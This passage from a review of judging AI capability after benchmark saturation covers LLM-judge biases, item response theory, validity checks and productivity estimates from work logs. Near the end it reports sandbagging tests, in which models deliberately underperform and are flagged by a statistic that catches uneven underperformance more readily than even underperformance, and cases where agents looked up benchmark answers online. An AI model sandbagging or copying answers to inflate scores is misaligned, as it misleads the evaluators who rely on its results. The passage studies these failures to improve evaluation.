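Dividing by k adjusts for how well the judge separates models of different capability. A narrow lead implies a larger capability gap when the judge barely separates even very different models.

The last step combines these estimates. Reference pairs never lie exactly on the fitted line, and if their variance around it is τ², an estimate from that benchmark has a variance of τ²/k². Its weight, or precision, is the inverse, ω = k²/τ². The researchers also included a prior, a starting guess that the target resembles the reference models. The prior is centred on their mean capability and has a weight of 1/s², where s² is the variance of their capabilities. The final estimate is the weighted average

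(Σ ω × estimate + mean/s²) / (Σ ω + 1/s²)

A target with no usable comparisons simply gets the mean of the reference models.

### An invented calculation

The following numbers are invented. A judge compares a target model 40 times with each of two reference models, one at θ = 1.0 and the other at θ = 0.4. The judge's sensitivity is 0.8, the estimate from each reference model has a weight of 2, and the prior has a mean of 0.8 and a weight of 4.

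| Source of the estimate | Target's wins | Log odds | Log odds / 0.8 | Estimate of θ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model at 1.0 | 30 of 40 | log(31/11) = 1.04 | 1.30 | 2.30 | 2 |
| Reference model at 0.4 | 34 of 40 | log(35/7) = 1.61 | 2.01 | 2.41 | 2 |
| Prior | – | – | – | 0.80 | 4 |

The two comparisons agree well. Winning 85% of the time against the weaker reference model implies nearly the same capability as winning 75% of the time against the stronger one. The combined estimate is

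(2 × 2.30 + 2 × 2.41 + 4 × 0.80) / 8 = 1.58

This estimate is much lower than either comparison suggests, because the prior has half of the total weight and pulls the estimate halfway back to 0.8. That pull is sensible when comparisons are few and noisy and the target is similar to the reference models. But targets are newer than their reference models and usually stronger. By the study's overall estimates, every target from early 2026 in science, coding and cybersecurity was above the mean of its reference models, so the prior pulled each estimate down.

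More comparisons reduce the prior's influence. With eight reference models, each with a weight of 2, the prior's share would fall from half to a fifth, and with eight reference models on each of three benchmarks it would be about 8%. However, the formula treats the estimates as independent evidence, although they depend on the same judge and largely the same transcripts from the target. If the judge overrates the target's way of writing, all the estimates will be too high, and the formula will give them more weight as their number grows.

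The weights also ignore uncertainty in k, which is estimated from at most 28 pairs of reference models. If the judge's true sensitivity in the example were 0.4, the first comparison would give a capability of 3.59 instead of 2.30. An evaluator should therefore report the capability estimate for several plausible values of k.

### A physics question that both models answered correctly

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* includes an item from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, that shows what a judge's choice can depend on. The question is about the possible energies of a simple quantum system. These energies are ε times the eigenvalues of a two-by-two matrix. The eigenvalues are +1 and −1, so the answer is +ε and −ε.

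GPT-OSS-20B answered in 722 characters, including its reasoning. It treated the result as classic and supported it with the fact that the matrix multiplied by itself gives the identity matrix. GLM-5.2 used 2,141 characters. It derived that fact from the algebra of the matrices and added that the eigenvalues must sum to zero.

The judge, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, preferred GLM-5.2 in both orders because of its more rigorous derivation. The derivation was more rigorous in one respect, because a matrix whose square is the identity could also have two eigenvalues of +1, and GLM-5.2's extra step rules this out. But GLM-5.2's final answer also states that the squares of the two eigenvalues sum to 1, when they sum to 2. Two numbers that sum to zero and whose squares sum to 1 are about ±0.71, so the argument as written leads to the wrong result, although the reasoning before the final answer contains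 a correct version. The judge missed the error in both orders. It missed it again when rating the transcripts one at a time, and gave both models a 6.

The researchers conclude that the preference depended on the presence of a derivation, not its correctness. The verdict was still right, since GLM-5.2 is by far the more capable model. A judge can be useful for this purpose without good reasons for its verdicts, provided it responds to a feature that is related to capability in the target model as it was in the reference models. Stronger models may well tend to write long derivations, but a developer could train a weak model to write them or a strong one to be brief, and calibration on the reference models would not reveal this.

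Judges do detect reasoning that is bad enough. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) used correct answers whose reasoning a language model had rewritten into nonsense. They tested ordinary judges and typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The rewriting lowered the typical typed decision model's probability of choosing the answer by 0.83. However, one rewritten answer divides a price by a number of unicorn horns, so the test is weak evidence about whether a judge would detect a single wrong number in a sound-looking proof.

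### Position bias

A judge is biased if its verdicts depend on something that should not matter, such as the order of the answers, their length or their formatting. Bias from the order, called position bias, seems to have shrunk a lot in ordinary chat comparisons. Lukassen and colleagues counted how many verdicts changed when two answers swapped places, and subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt again. The difference was at most 6 in 100 for five judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two older ones. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a collection of chat answers with human preferences. They measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 0.5, and found values from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B.

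These figures do not carry over to harder comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 had a position bias of only 0.004 on MT-Bench, but it showed one of the most visible position effects in *Tampered ML* (2026), where judges had to tell a machine-learning research design from a version with a planted flaw. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.041 on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that it strongly favoured whichever text came second in a test on summaries. The difference is clearest for the older GPT-4o-mini, as Norman and colleagues found that swapping the answers changed its verdict on 12.7% of MT-Bench items and 38.0% of JudgeBench items, which have objectively correct answers. On one set of long texts in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), its verdicts were inconsistent for 78.7% of pairs.

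Solved-test transcripts are often long, and all of them are correct, so they are probably among the harder ones to compare. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 on average, and when it had to pick a winner, its choice was often unstable.

Showing each pair in both orders prevents position bias from favouring either model, but it doesn't recover the information lost when the judge decides by position. Suppose a judge decides 40% of items purely by position and picks the stronger model in 90% of the rest. The items decided by position give one win to each model, so the stronger model's overall win rate falls to 74%. Win rates between reference models shrink in the same way, which lowers k, so the final estimate becomes noisier but stays roughly where it should be. The lower k doesn't fully compensate if position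 matters more for the target than for the reference models, for instance because the target writes much longer transcripts. The target's win rates would then be too close to one half, and its estimate would be too close to the reference models.

Counting a pair as a draw when a judge's verdict changes with the order of the designs can discard a correct observation. When judges in *Tampered ML* chose the sound design in only one of the two orders, their explanations for that choice usually identified the planted flaw. This happened in more than 86% of cases for the more capable judges, and in 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. However, an evaluator has no simple way to tell which of the two verdicts to keep.

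### Length and style

The evidence on whether length affects verdicts is contradictory. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between the difference in length and the verdict, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They warn against generalising from this result because they used a single set of judging instructions and switched off the judges' reasoning. The result is also a little odd, because longer answers are often more complete, so even an unbiased judge should prefer them somewhat.

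In a controlled test, Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026) showed five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, almost three times as long. He measured length bias as the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although both showed almost no length bias in the larger study. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers, at −0.12. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 judges penalised padding. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, both language models and people favoured longer responses, with a bias of 17.3% for the models and 12.9% for people.

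A judge that penalises empty repetition may still reward the extra steps in GLM-5.2's answer, and should do so if they are sound. The regression on counted features, which include length, predicted capability much less accurately than pairwise judges did, which is some evidence that the judges measure more than length.

Formatting is a more serious problem for capability estimates. Soumik showed the judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that produces headings and bullet points. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the preference for markdown was between 0.40 and 0.76 for four of the five judges, and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On a subset of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while those four judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Swapping the order does not remove this bias. Models in the same family also tend to format their answers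 alike, so the bias could shift the results of all of a target's comparisons in the same direction.

Lukassen and colleagues found that rewriting answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful affected the judgments of both the 2026 judges and the typed decision models. Rewriting the better answer in this way cut a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Some of this drop may be justified, since an angry rewrite can also be less clear.

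Comparisons seem more vulnerable to such features than ratings. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), adding distractions such as an assertive tone changed pairwise preferences more often than scores for single answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reviews earlier work that found the same weakness, but also found that comparisons agree better with human judgments. Seeing two answers side by side may magnify small differences of every kind, which would explain both results. In the physics example, the comparison detected a real difference between the models that the ratings missed, but it also reflected a preference for derivations, whether or not they were right.

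### Reducing the biases

Better instructions help some judges. Soumik showed judges the answers in both orders and had them score five criteria and reason step by step. Together, these changes raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were smaller and not statistically significant. Human preferences differ from capability, so an evaluator would need to check that the new instructions also improve predictions for left-out reference models. Removing the formatting from all transcripts before judging is easy and worth testing in the same way.

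Collecting more transcripts is a less reliable remedy. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* reports two cases where predictions got worse as the number of items grew: pairwise predictions for mathematics in early 2026, and rating-based predictions for science in an earlier period. The paper attributes this to systematic errors by the judge, which accumulate instead of averaging out.

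Averaging the predictions of three judges was little better than using a single well-chosen judge in most cases, although it substantially reduced the error in mathematics in two of the earlier periods. A likely explanation is that the judges make the same mistakes and so can't correct each other. Lukassen and colleagues found that nearly the same prompts changed the verdicts of typed decision models and of the 2026 judges, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two sets of prompt effects. Judges' bias towards their own transcripts seems to be a smaller worry, since excluding the cases in which a model judged itself didn't change the results of the transcript study.

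A judge that repeats its verdicts consistently can still be biased. Of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias but also the highest agreement with itself on repeated comparisons, at 0.992. They recommend measuring both position bias and self-agreement, and testing a judge on at least two benchmarks.

An evaluator can also measure a bias directly in units of capability by padding or reformatting some reference models' transcripts without changing their content, repeating the comparisons, and seeing how far the estimates move. For example, if padding raised a model's wins from 30 to 34 out of 40, then with k = 0.8 the estimate from that comparison would rise by 0.72 units, even though the model's capability had not changed.

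The evaluator should alter the stronger and weaker models' transcripts separately, because a bias can look like accuracy if only one side is altered. Lukassen and colleagues found that adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised the typical typed decision model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%.

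## Testing whether the score predicts capability

A regression gives an estimate for any target model, even if that estimate doesn't reflect the model's capability. To check whether it does, an evaluator compares the estimates with a criterion, an independent measure of the same models' capability. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes how people infer more from a test result than it shows. They conclude that a system that passed 430 of 500 questions has strong reasoning ability, as if its score would carry over to reworded questions, other formats and real use. Estimating capability from solved-test transcripts involves the same kind of inference with less evidence, because every answer used is correct.

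*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* uses a model's ability on harder items as the criterion, where harder items are those that at least one of the three strongest reference models got wrong. In science and mathematics, the items are questions with definite answers, such as recent competition problems. In coding and cybersecurity, they are longer tasks in which the model uses tools, for instance to repair real software or find a string hidden in a practice system.

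### Measuring ability with item response theory

The share of hard items that a model solves would be a simple criterion, but the set of hard items changes every half-year as the strongest models improve. Item response theory keeps the results on one scale. In the version the researchers used, the probability that a model with ability θ solves an item is

P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability near that difficulty. The guessing floor c is the chance of answering correctly without any ability. The researchers set c to 1/k for a question with k options and to zero for an open question.

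On a four-option question with c = 0.25, discrimination a = 1.2 and difficulty b = 1, a model of ability 0 answers correctly with probability 0.42, and a model of ability 1.7 with probability 0.77. The two models in the physics example have about these abilities. If the discrimination were 3, the probabilities would be 0.29 and 0.92, so the question would separate the models much better. If the difficulty were −4 and the discrimination still 1.2, both models would be right more than 99% of the time. A saturated benchmark consists largely of such questions.

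*Position* (2025) points out that two models with the same accuracy can have different estimated abilities, because items with high discrimination count for more. Suppose a test has two open questions, both of difficulty 0, with discriminations of 2 and 0.5. A model that solves only the first gets a maximum-likelihood ability estimate of about +0.86, while a model that solves only the second gets about −0.86. This difference is sensible only if the discriminations are right.

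The researchers estimated the discriminations and difficulties from the answers of all the models in a domain. They held these values fixed and estimated each model's ability again from the hard items alone. The ability scale therefore depends partly on the target models' answers. The prediction methods still don't use the targets' abilities as input, but an evaluator with a new model and no answers to the hard items couldn't build the same scale. The hardest items would be especially difficult to place, since perhaps no reference model has solved them.

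### How far to trust the scale

Psychologists developed item response theory for tests taken by thousands of people, whereas AI benchmarks usually have far more items and are run on far fewer models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six language-model benchmarks and compared four ways of fitting item response models. The classical methods can become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster methods can give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there are few AI models or when their abilities don't follow a normal distribution.

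One cause is that, with few models, it often happens by chance that every stronger model solves an item and every weaker one fails it. The curve that fits best is then a vertical step, which means infinite discrimination. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues measured this effect in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), using safety benchmarks answered by up to 192 models. They split the models into random halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and checked the discrimination of those items in the other half. The items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that models should refuse, and 38% on the similar HarmBench. Priors that pull extreme values towards typical ones raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

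Estimates of difficulty look steadier. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 between difficulties estimated from two random halves of 1,000 models. But those models reduce to 50 combinations of family and size, so each half contains near-copies of models in the other. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports average correlations of at least 0.97 when the researchers dropped one of twelve models and refitted the rest. That is a mild test because the other eleven models stay the same, and a new set of twelve would be more informative.

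The transcript study lists abilities for 48 models in science and mathematics, but for only 23 in coding and cybersecurity, where it reports its largest gains. With so few models, its discrimination estimates for individual items in those two domains could easily be wrong. Its estimates of the models' abilities are probably more reliable. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found in simulations that adding models mainly improved the item estimates, while adding items mainly improved the ability estimates, and the coding domain has 258 items. Repeating the whole comparison with the share of hard items solved in place of θ would be a simple check.

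A stable scale can still measure the wrong thing. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, criticizes latent factor models, which explain many benchmark scores by a few underlying abilities. Larger models do better at almost everything, so the main "ability" these methods find is often little more than a proxy for parameter count. Observational scaling laws, which compress many scores into a few numbers and use those to predict other scores, have the same weakness and also ignore measurement error.

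In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, a model's size influences its capabilities, and these influence its scores, which also include measurement error. When Kearns fitted all three to results from a public leaderboard, the structured model had no dominant size factor. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted set more accurately than the scaling laws did.

A judge reading transcripts could also do well just by recognising which of two models was larger, if the criterion mostly tracked size. Size doesn't fully determine ability in the transcript study. In coding, for example, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 has an estimated ability of 1.13, compared with 0.86 for Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, though the uncertainties overlap. But the researchers didn't compare their judges with a prediction from size alone.

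### Designing a fair test

An evaluator should hold out whole models, not individual transcripts. If a model's transcripts are split between calibration and test, a regression can score the test transcripts by matching the model's style to its known capability. Kwon and Zou's classifier shows that a model's style can be recognised even from free text.

Related models cause a milder version of the same problem. The transcript study holds out whole models, but six of its eight targets from early 2026 are GLM, Kimi or Qwen models, and all three families also appear among the reference models. In three of the four domains, the judge chosen for that period was also a Kimi model. The researchers' check on self-judgement does not cover judges scoring their own successors. Holding out every model from a developer would be a stricter test.

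The calibration should also use only models older than the targets. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues held out a random quarter of their models, which is reasonable for shortening a test. But a random split puts models newer than the targets into the calibration set, so it would be too easy a check of whether the method can estimate a new model's capability.

The signal and the criterion must be available for the same models, so a large table of scores may support only a very small regression. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collected public records for 62 AI systems. Of these, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a time horizon from the evaluator METR, which measures how long a task a system can complete. Only seven had both.

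Finally, the method has to beat a baseline that ignores the transcripts, and the comparison has to account for the uncertainty in the predictions. In the transcript study, the baseline gives every target the mean ability of the reference models. The researchers put a probability distribution around each prediction for a target and set its width from the typical size of each method's errors on left-out reference models. They then took the logarithm of the ratio of the densities that the method's and the baseline's distributions gave to the target's true ability. A method does badly on this measure if its distributions are too narrow for its errors on the targets, even if its average error is small.

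### Results for sixteen later models

The main test had eight target models from late 2025 and eight from early 2026. Pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.34), compared with 1.37 for the baseline. An error of 0.26 means the estimates were typically off by about half a unit of ability. On the four-option question above, increasing ability from 1.0 to 1.5 raises the chance of success from 0.63 to 0.73.

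| Method | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.65 | 1.32 | 2.14 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| Counted features | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.70* | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| Embeddings | 0.40* | 0.66 | 1.69 | 1.29* | 1.01 |
| Ratings | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.41 | 1.48 | 1.01 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.14* | 0.26* | 0.26* |

An asterisk marks a significant improvement over the baseline on the likelihood measure. Pairwise judging had the lowest error in every domain, but its improvement was significant only in coding and cybersecurity. The embeddings' gain in cybersecurity was also significant, but tiny. Coding and cybersecurity differ from the other domains both in subject and in requiring tools, so it isn't clear which difference helps the judge.

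The fivefold reduction in average error probably overstates the improvement, because it depends heavily on targets for which the baseline was far off. The researchers also fitted a more cautious statistical model to the individual errors and estimated the error of pairwise judging at 0.42 times the baseline's, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.93. Even that interval may be too narrow, because the eight targets in a period share the same reference models and several are related to each other.

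The definition of saturation matters too, because in the main test weaker models could still fail a "saturated" item. When the researchers counted an item as saturated only if all the reference and target models of a period solved it, the error of pairwise judging rose from 0.19 to 0.49 times the baseline's. The ratio was still only 0.19 in coding, but it was 1.18 in science, where the method lost its advantage. Part of the change comes from the criterion itself, since the excluded items move into the hard set and alter the measured abilities. But the stricter condition is the closest to a benchmark that every model passes, and under it the method has proved useful only for tasks with tools.

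### Comparison with a simple time trend

The baseline is weak because newer models are usually better, and it includes no improvement. A fairer baseline would add the most recent improvement. For early 2026, for example, it would be the mean ability of the late-2025 models plus the rise in mean ability between early and late 2025. Calculating this requires no transcripts.

The transcript study doesn't include such a trend, but its list of model abilities is enough to calculate one. The listed abilities come from all the items in a domain, not just the hard ones, so the raw errors below aren't directly comparable with those above. The last two columns therefore give each method's error as a share of the baseline error on the same scale. The list has no coding or cybersecurity abilities from before early 2025, so it can't be used to calculate a trend for late 2025 in those two domains.

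| Targets | Baseline error | Trend error | Trend as share of baseline | Pairwise judging as share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, late 2025 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 44% | 20% |
| Mathematics, late 2025 | 1.50 | 0.36 | 24% | 12% |
| Science, early 2026 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 26% | 56% |
| Mathematics, early 2026 (seven targets) | 0.21 | 0.55 | about 260% | 139% |
| Coding, early 2026 | 1.15 | 0.14 | 13% | 7% |
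| Cybersecurity, early 2026 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 15% | 12% |

Averaged over these six cases, the trend removes about two thirds of the baseline error, and pairwise judging removes a little under four fifths. Pairwise judging did better in five of the six, so the transcripts do seem to add some information. But anyone who knows a model's release date and expects progress to continue could get most of the reported gain. In mathematics, progress slowed in early 2026 and the trend overshot badly. Evidence from the model itself ought to help in such a case, but pairwise judging, though more accurate than the trend, still did worse than assuming no progress.

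A trend gives every target in a period the same ability, so it can't show which of two new models is better. To test whether the judges can, one can compare their error with that of a baseline that assigns every target the targets' true mean ability. In coding in late 2025, the baseline's error would have been about 0.62 and the error of pairwise judging was 0.17, so the judges must have told those models apart. In science in early 2026, the baseline's error would have been about 0.03 and the judges' error was 0.25. The targets' abilities there ranged only from 1.22 to 1.76, so a typical miss was about as large as the whole range.

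The judges could have ranked the models perfectly in science and still placed them all half a unit too low, so I wouldn't conclude that they had no idea of the order. Reporting rank correlations within each period would settle this. An evaluator could combine the two methods by centring the prior in the pairwise formula on the trend instead of the reference models' mean.

### Which parts of a transcript matter

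The researchers repeated the predictions on a smaller set of items after removing the reasoning, the tool use or the ordinary messages from every transcript. Removing the messages made no significant difference anywhere. Removing the reasoning raised the error of pairwise judging from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. In mathematics the rise from 0.31 to 0.51 was not significant, although reasoning made up over 90% of the text.

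Removing the tool use raised the error from 0.20 to 0.79 in cybersecurity but left it unchanged in coding, although tool use is about half of the transcript in both. This may be because a coding model's reasoning already describes what its commands do, while in cybersecurity the judge needs to see whether an attack worked. Tests on separate thirds of the transcript are consistent with this explanation. In cybersecurity, removing the last third raised the error most, and only the last third beat the baseline by itself, whereas in coding any third did.

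Companies with the strongest models often hide their models' reasoning. Without the reasoning, the error in science was higher than the baseline's, but in coding it was still less than a third of the baseline's. The researchers tested six closed models in coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with the reasoning hidden for every model. Pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six, and no other method did significantly better than the baseline. This is encouraging, partly because most of these models come from developers with no model in the reference set. However, coding is the domain where the method is most likely to work without the reasoning, and nobody has shown the same result for closed models in science or mathematics.

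### Failure on the first reasoning models

The worst failure came in early 2025, when the targets first included reasoning models but the reference models did not. In mathematics, the judges underestimated the five reasoning models, and the squared error of pairwise judging was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for the other three. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37, not a significant change, so transcript length doesn't fully explain the failure.

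The counted features did much worse. Their mean squared error was 38 in science and 578 in mathematics, so their predictions were typically off by about 6 and 24 units, while all the models in the study lie within about 6 units of each other. A time trend would also have fallen short in mathematics, but its error would have been about 62% of the baseline, compared with 116% for pairwise judging.

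Leaving out one reference model at a time couldn't have revealed the problem, because each omitted model resembled the rest. The reported interval was based on the errors from that same test, so it couldn't reflect the problem either. An evaluator should therefore not rely on the interval when the transcripts are of an unfamiliar kind. The evaluator can check whether the target's features, such as the length of its reasoning, lie within the range of the reference models, and withhold the estimate if they don't.

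Pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of ten cases across science and mathematics over five half-years, so early 2025 was not the only bad period. Old reference models also increase the error. For science targets from early 2026, the error was 0.25 with references from late 2025, 0.47 with references from early 2025 and 10.39 with references from 2023. Greater ability alone seems to be less of a problem, because in the main test the error did not grow as targets moved further above the strongest reference model. When the researchers predicted older models from newer ones, the error also grew with distance in time. The error therefore probably comes from changes in how models write and work, and an evaluator has to renew the reference set regularly, with hard tests for each new set of models.

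### Discriminant validity

Besides predicting a criterion, a score needs discriminant validity, which means it is largely independent of the things it isn't supposed to measure. For example, a score for mathematical ability should correlate more strongly with mathematical ability than with coding ability, model size, release date or neat formatting. Costa lists tests of discriminant validity and tests against a criterion among the requirements for any forecast about "reasoning" or "autonomy".

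A test's label is a poor guide to what it measures. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on eight safety benchmarks and looked for factors that explained the correlations between these estimates. AdvBench and HarmBench both measure whether models refuse harmful requests, yet they fell on different factors. HarmBench scores had a strong negative correlation with scores on a test of whether models answer harmless requests that sound harmful. So a model can raise its HarmBench score partly by refusing more of everything. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends running the same kind of analysis on individual items to check whether a benchmark reflects the intended capability or artefacts such as formatting and leaked answers.

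One experiment in the transcript study works as a test of discriminant validity, although the researchers present it as a test of transfer. They calibrated the judge's verdicts on transcripts from one domain to predict ability in another. Coding and cybersecurity transcripts predicted ability in mathematics and science with errors between 0.08 and 0.31. Predictions from those domains' own transcripts had errors of 0.42 for mathematics and 0.21 for science. The judge's verdicts on software repair therefore predicted mathematical ability about as well as its verdicts on mathematics did.

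The verdicts on coding transcripts apparently reflect general capability, so they are useful for estimating how advanced a model is overall but less useful for showing that it is strong at mathematics in particular. Mathematics and science transcripts were more specific only in that neither predicted coding or cybersecurity ability significantly better than the baseline.

Most models in the study are good at everything or at nothing, which makes general and specific ability hard to separate. Models with uneven abilities are more informative. MiniMax-M2, for example, had the highest estimated coding ability of the eight models from late 2025 but ranked only sixth in mathematics. A method that measures the two abilities separately should reproduce both ranks, while one that measures general quality would place the model near the middle in both. A set of uneven models would be a better test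 than a larger set of evenly skilled ones.

### Reading the logs

All of these comparisons assume that the criterion is right, which depends on pass-or-fail results from automatic graders. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that nobody can trust such results without reading the logs of what the agent did. They read hundreds of logs and collected published cases of scores that overstated or understated capability. Some scores were too high because agents found the answers to cybersecurity challenges in online blogs or took a software fix from the project's later history. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% less capable than it was.

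In one case study, agents handled requests from simulated airline customers in a test called τ-Bench Airline. The strict version of the score counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks caused this score to understate the agents' performance by nearly 50%.

Errors like these can make a good method look bad. Suppose a target model solves several hard cybersecurity items by looking up the answers. Its measured ability will be too high, and a judge that correctly placed it lower will appear to have underestimated it. The transcript study reduced this risk by using a version of one benchmark without the 22 challenges that needed the internet. Such errors can also hide a judge's mistake. If the target looked up answers on the easy items too, the judge may overrate it because of a confident solution that the model didn't work out. The judge's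 estimate and the measured ability will then match because both are too high.

Reading every log is rarely possible, so an evaluator might start with the models whose estimates are furthest from the criterion and read both their hard-item logs and the transcripts the judge saw. Kirgis and colleagues recommend first deciding what the reading is meant to establish, because the purpose determines how much proof is needed. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that a dangerous action occurs, so the main risk is overlooking instances of it. Correcting a capability score requires more proof, because the evaluator has to know how many of the recorded passes and failures are wrong. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) treats this kind of reading as quality control and applies it to Cybench, one of the two cybersecurity benchmarks in the transcript study.

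Item response theory can help an auditor decide which logs to read. A model that fails easy items while solving hard ones produces an improbable pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this to look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). They instructed models to be as cautious as possible on only some items in a safety benchmark, and their statistic flagged at least 80% of these runs, at a threshold that also flags 10% of ordinary models. The statistic is less suited to a model that holds back evenly on every item, because its answers look like those of a weaker model. In that case the auditor needs an earlier ability estimate for comparison.

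All the transcripts in these experiments come from set tasks, so the results don't validate capability estimates from near-unconstrained generation. A strict test on Kwon and Zou's samples would be very small, because holding out one model family would leave only three for calibration.

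## Estimating capability from records of real work

Work records, the logs of models doing real tasks for users, rarely include correct answers to grade against, so researchers tend to have a judge read each log and estimate how long a skilled person would have needed to do the work without AI. They then compare that estimate with the time the user spent, or look for signs that the work succeeded, and average the results over many logs.

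An estimate from records of real work describes a person and a model working together on whatever the person needed that day. Most of the difficulty is in using it to draw conclusions about the model alone.

### Seven people and 5,305 transcripts

In February 2026, METR published a prototype of this method by its researcher Amy Deng. She collected 5,305 transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff had produced in January with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For each person and day, she calculated

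time-savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

Deng used timestamps to measure the time with AI, adding up the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted only once, even if the person was working with several agents. To estimate the time without AI, GPT-4o first summarised what the agent did, leaving the code changes intact. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful part of the output. It was instructed to exclude failed or abandoned work, setting up agents, and fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.

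The central estimates of the factors ranged from 2.1 to 11.6, or from about 1.5 to 13 after allowing for day-to-day variation. All seven people used the same product in the same month, so most of this spread presumably comes from the people and their tasks. The person with the highest factor ran 2.3 main agents at once on average, compared with 1.1 to 1.5 for the others, and used Claude Code for more than 11 hours on a typical active day. Taken literally, a factor of 11.6 over that many hours implies about 130 hours of unaided work a day, which is more than three ordinary working weeks.

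That person also accounts for about half of all the hours in the study, so weighting the seven factors by hours of use gives an average of about 8. The simple mean is 5.1 and the median is 3.9.

Deng calls the factor a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive these people became. They chose tasks where they expected the agent to help, including some they would otherwise have skipped. They also specialise in their work, so they would have been faster than a generic experienced engineer. The judge probably overestimated too, because it tended to count work as successful when a user left without complaining, and it couldn't detect when a later session undid earlier work.

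The factor also covers only the hours spent with Claude Code. In Deng's example, a researcher who codes for four hours at a factor of 4 and spends another four in meetings has an overall gain of 2.5, if all the extra code is counted at full value. If the researcher did only the work that used to fill the day, it would take five hours instead of eight, a gain of 1.6. The bound could be too low for someone who gained even more from AI outside coding, but Deng thinks this is unlikely for these staff.

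### Checking the time estimates

Deng compared the judge's estimates with 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated the unaided time for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated it for eight more from the resulting issues and pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and usually higher. The correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of estimates was 0.83.

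She notes that this is higher than the corresponding figures in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). However, Deng measured agreement with people's guesses, whereas Anthropic measured agreement with recorded working times. A judge that makes the same mistakes as people about how long work takes would score well only on Deng's measure.

Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations from its chat service and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long the user had spent on it. The estimated time without AI averaged 1.4 hours, and the estimated time saving was about 80%. Anthropic checked Claude's estimates of unaided time against 1,000 open-source software tasks with recorded working times. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers'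 own estimates.

Anthropic describes Claude as only slightly worse than the developers, which is fair for ranking tasks. But on the logarithmic scale, the correlation with recorded times was 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers, so Claude's estimates accounted for about 21% of the variation and the developers' for about 45%. The test was hard because Claude saw only each task's title and description. It might do better with a whole conversation, but it might do worse outside software. Nobody checked Claude's estimates of how long users spent, which make up the other half of the ratio, and Deng's timestamps are an advantage here.

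Rewording the question barely changed Claude's answers, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions. This is evidence that its estimates are consistent, but not that they are accurate. Claude also overestimated how long short tasks took and underestimated long ones, so its estimates would probably understate a shift towards longer work.

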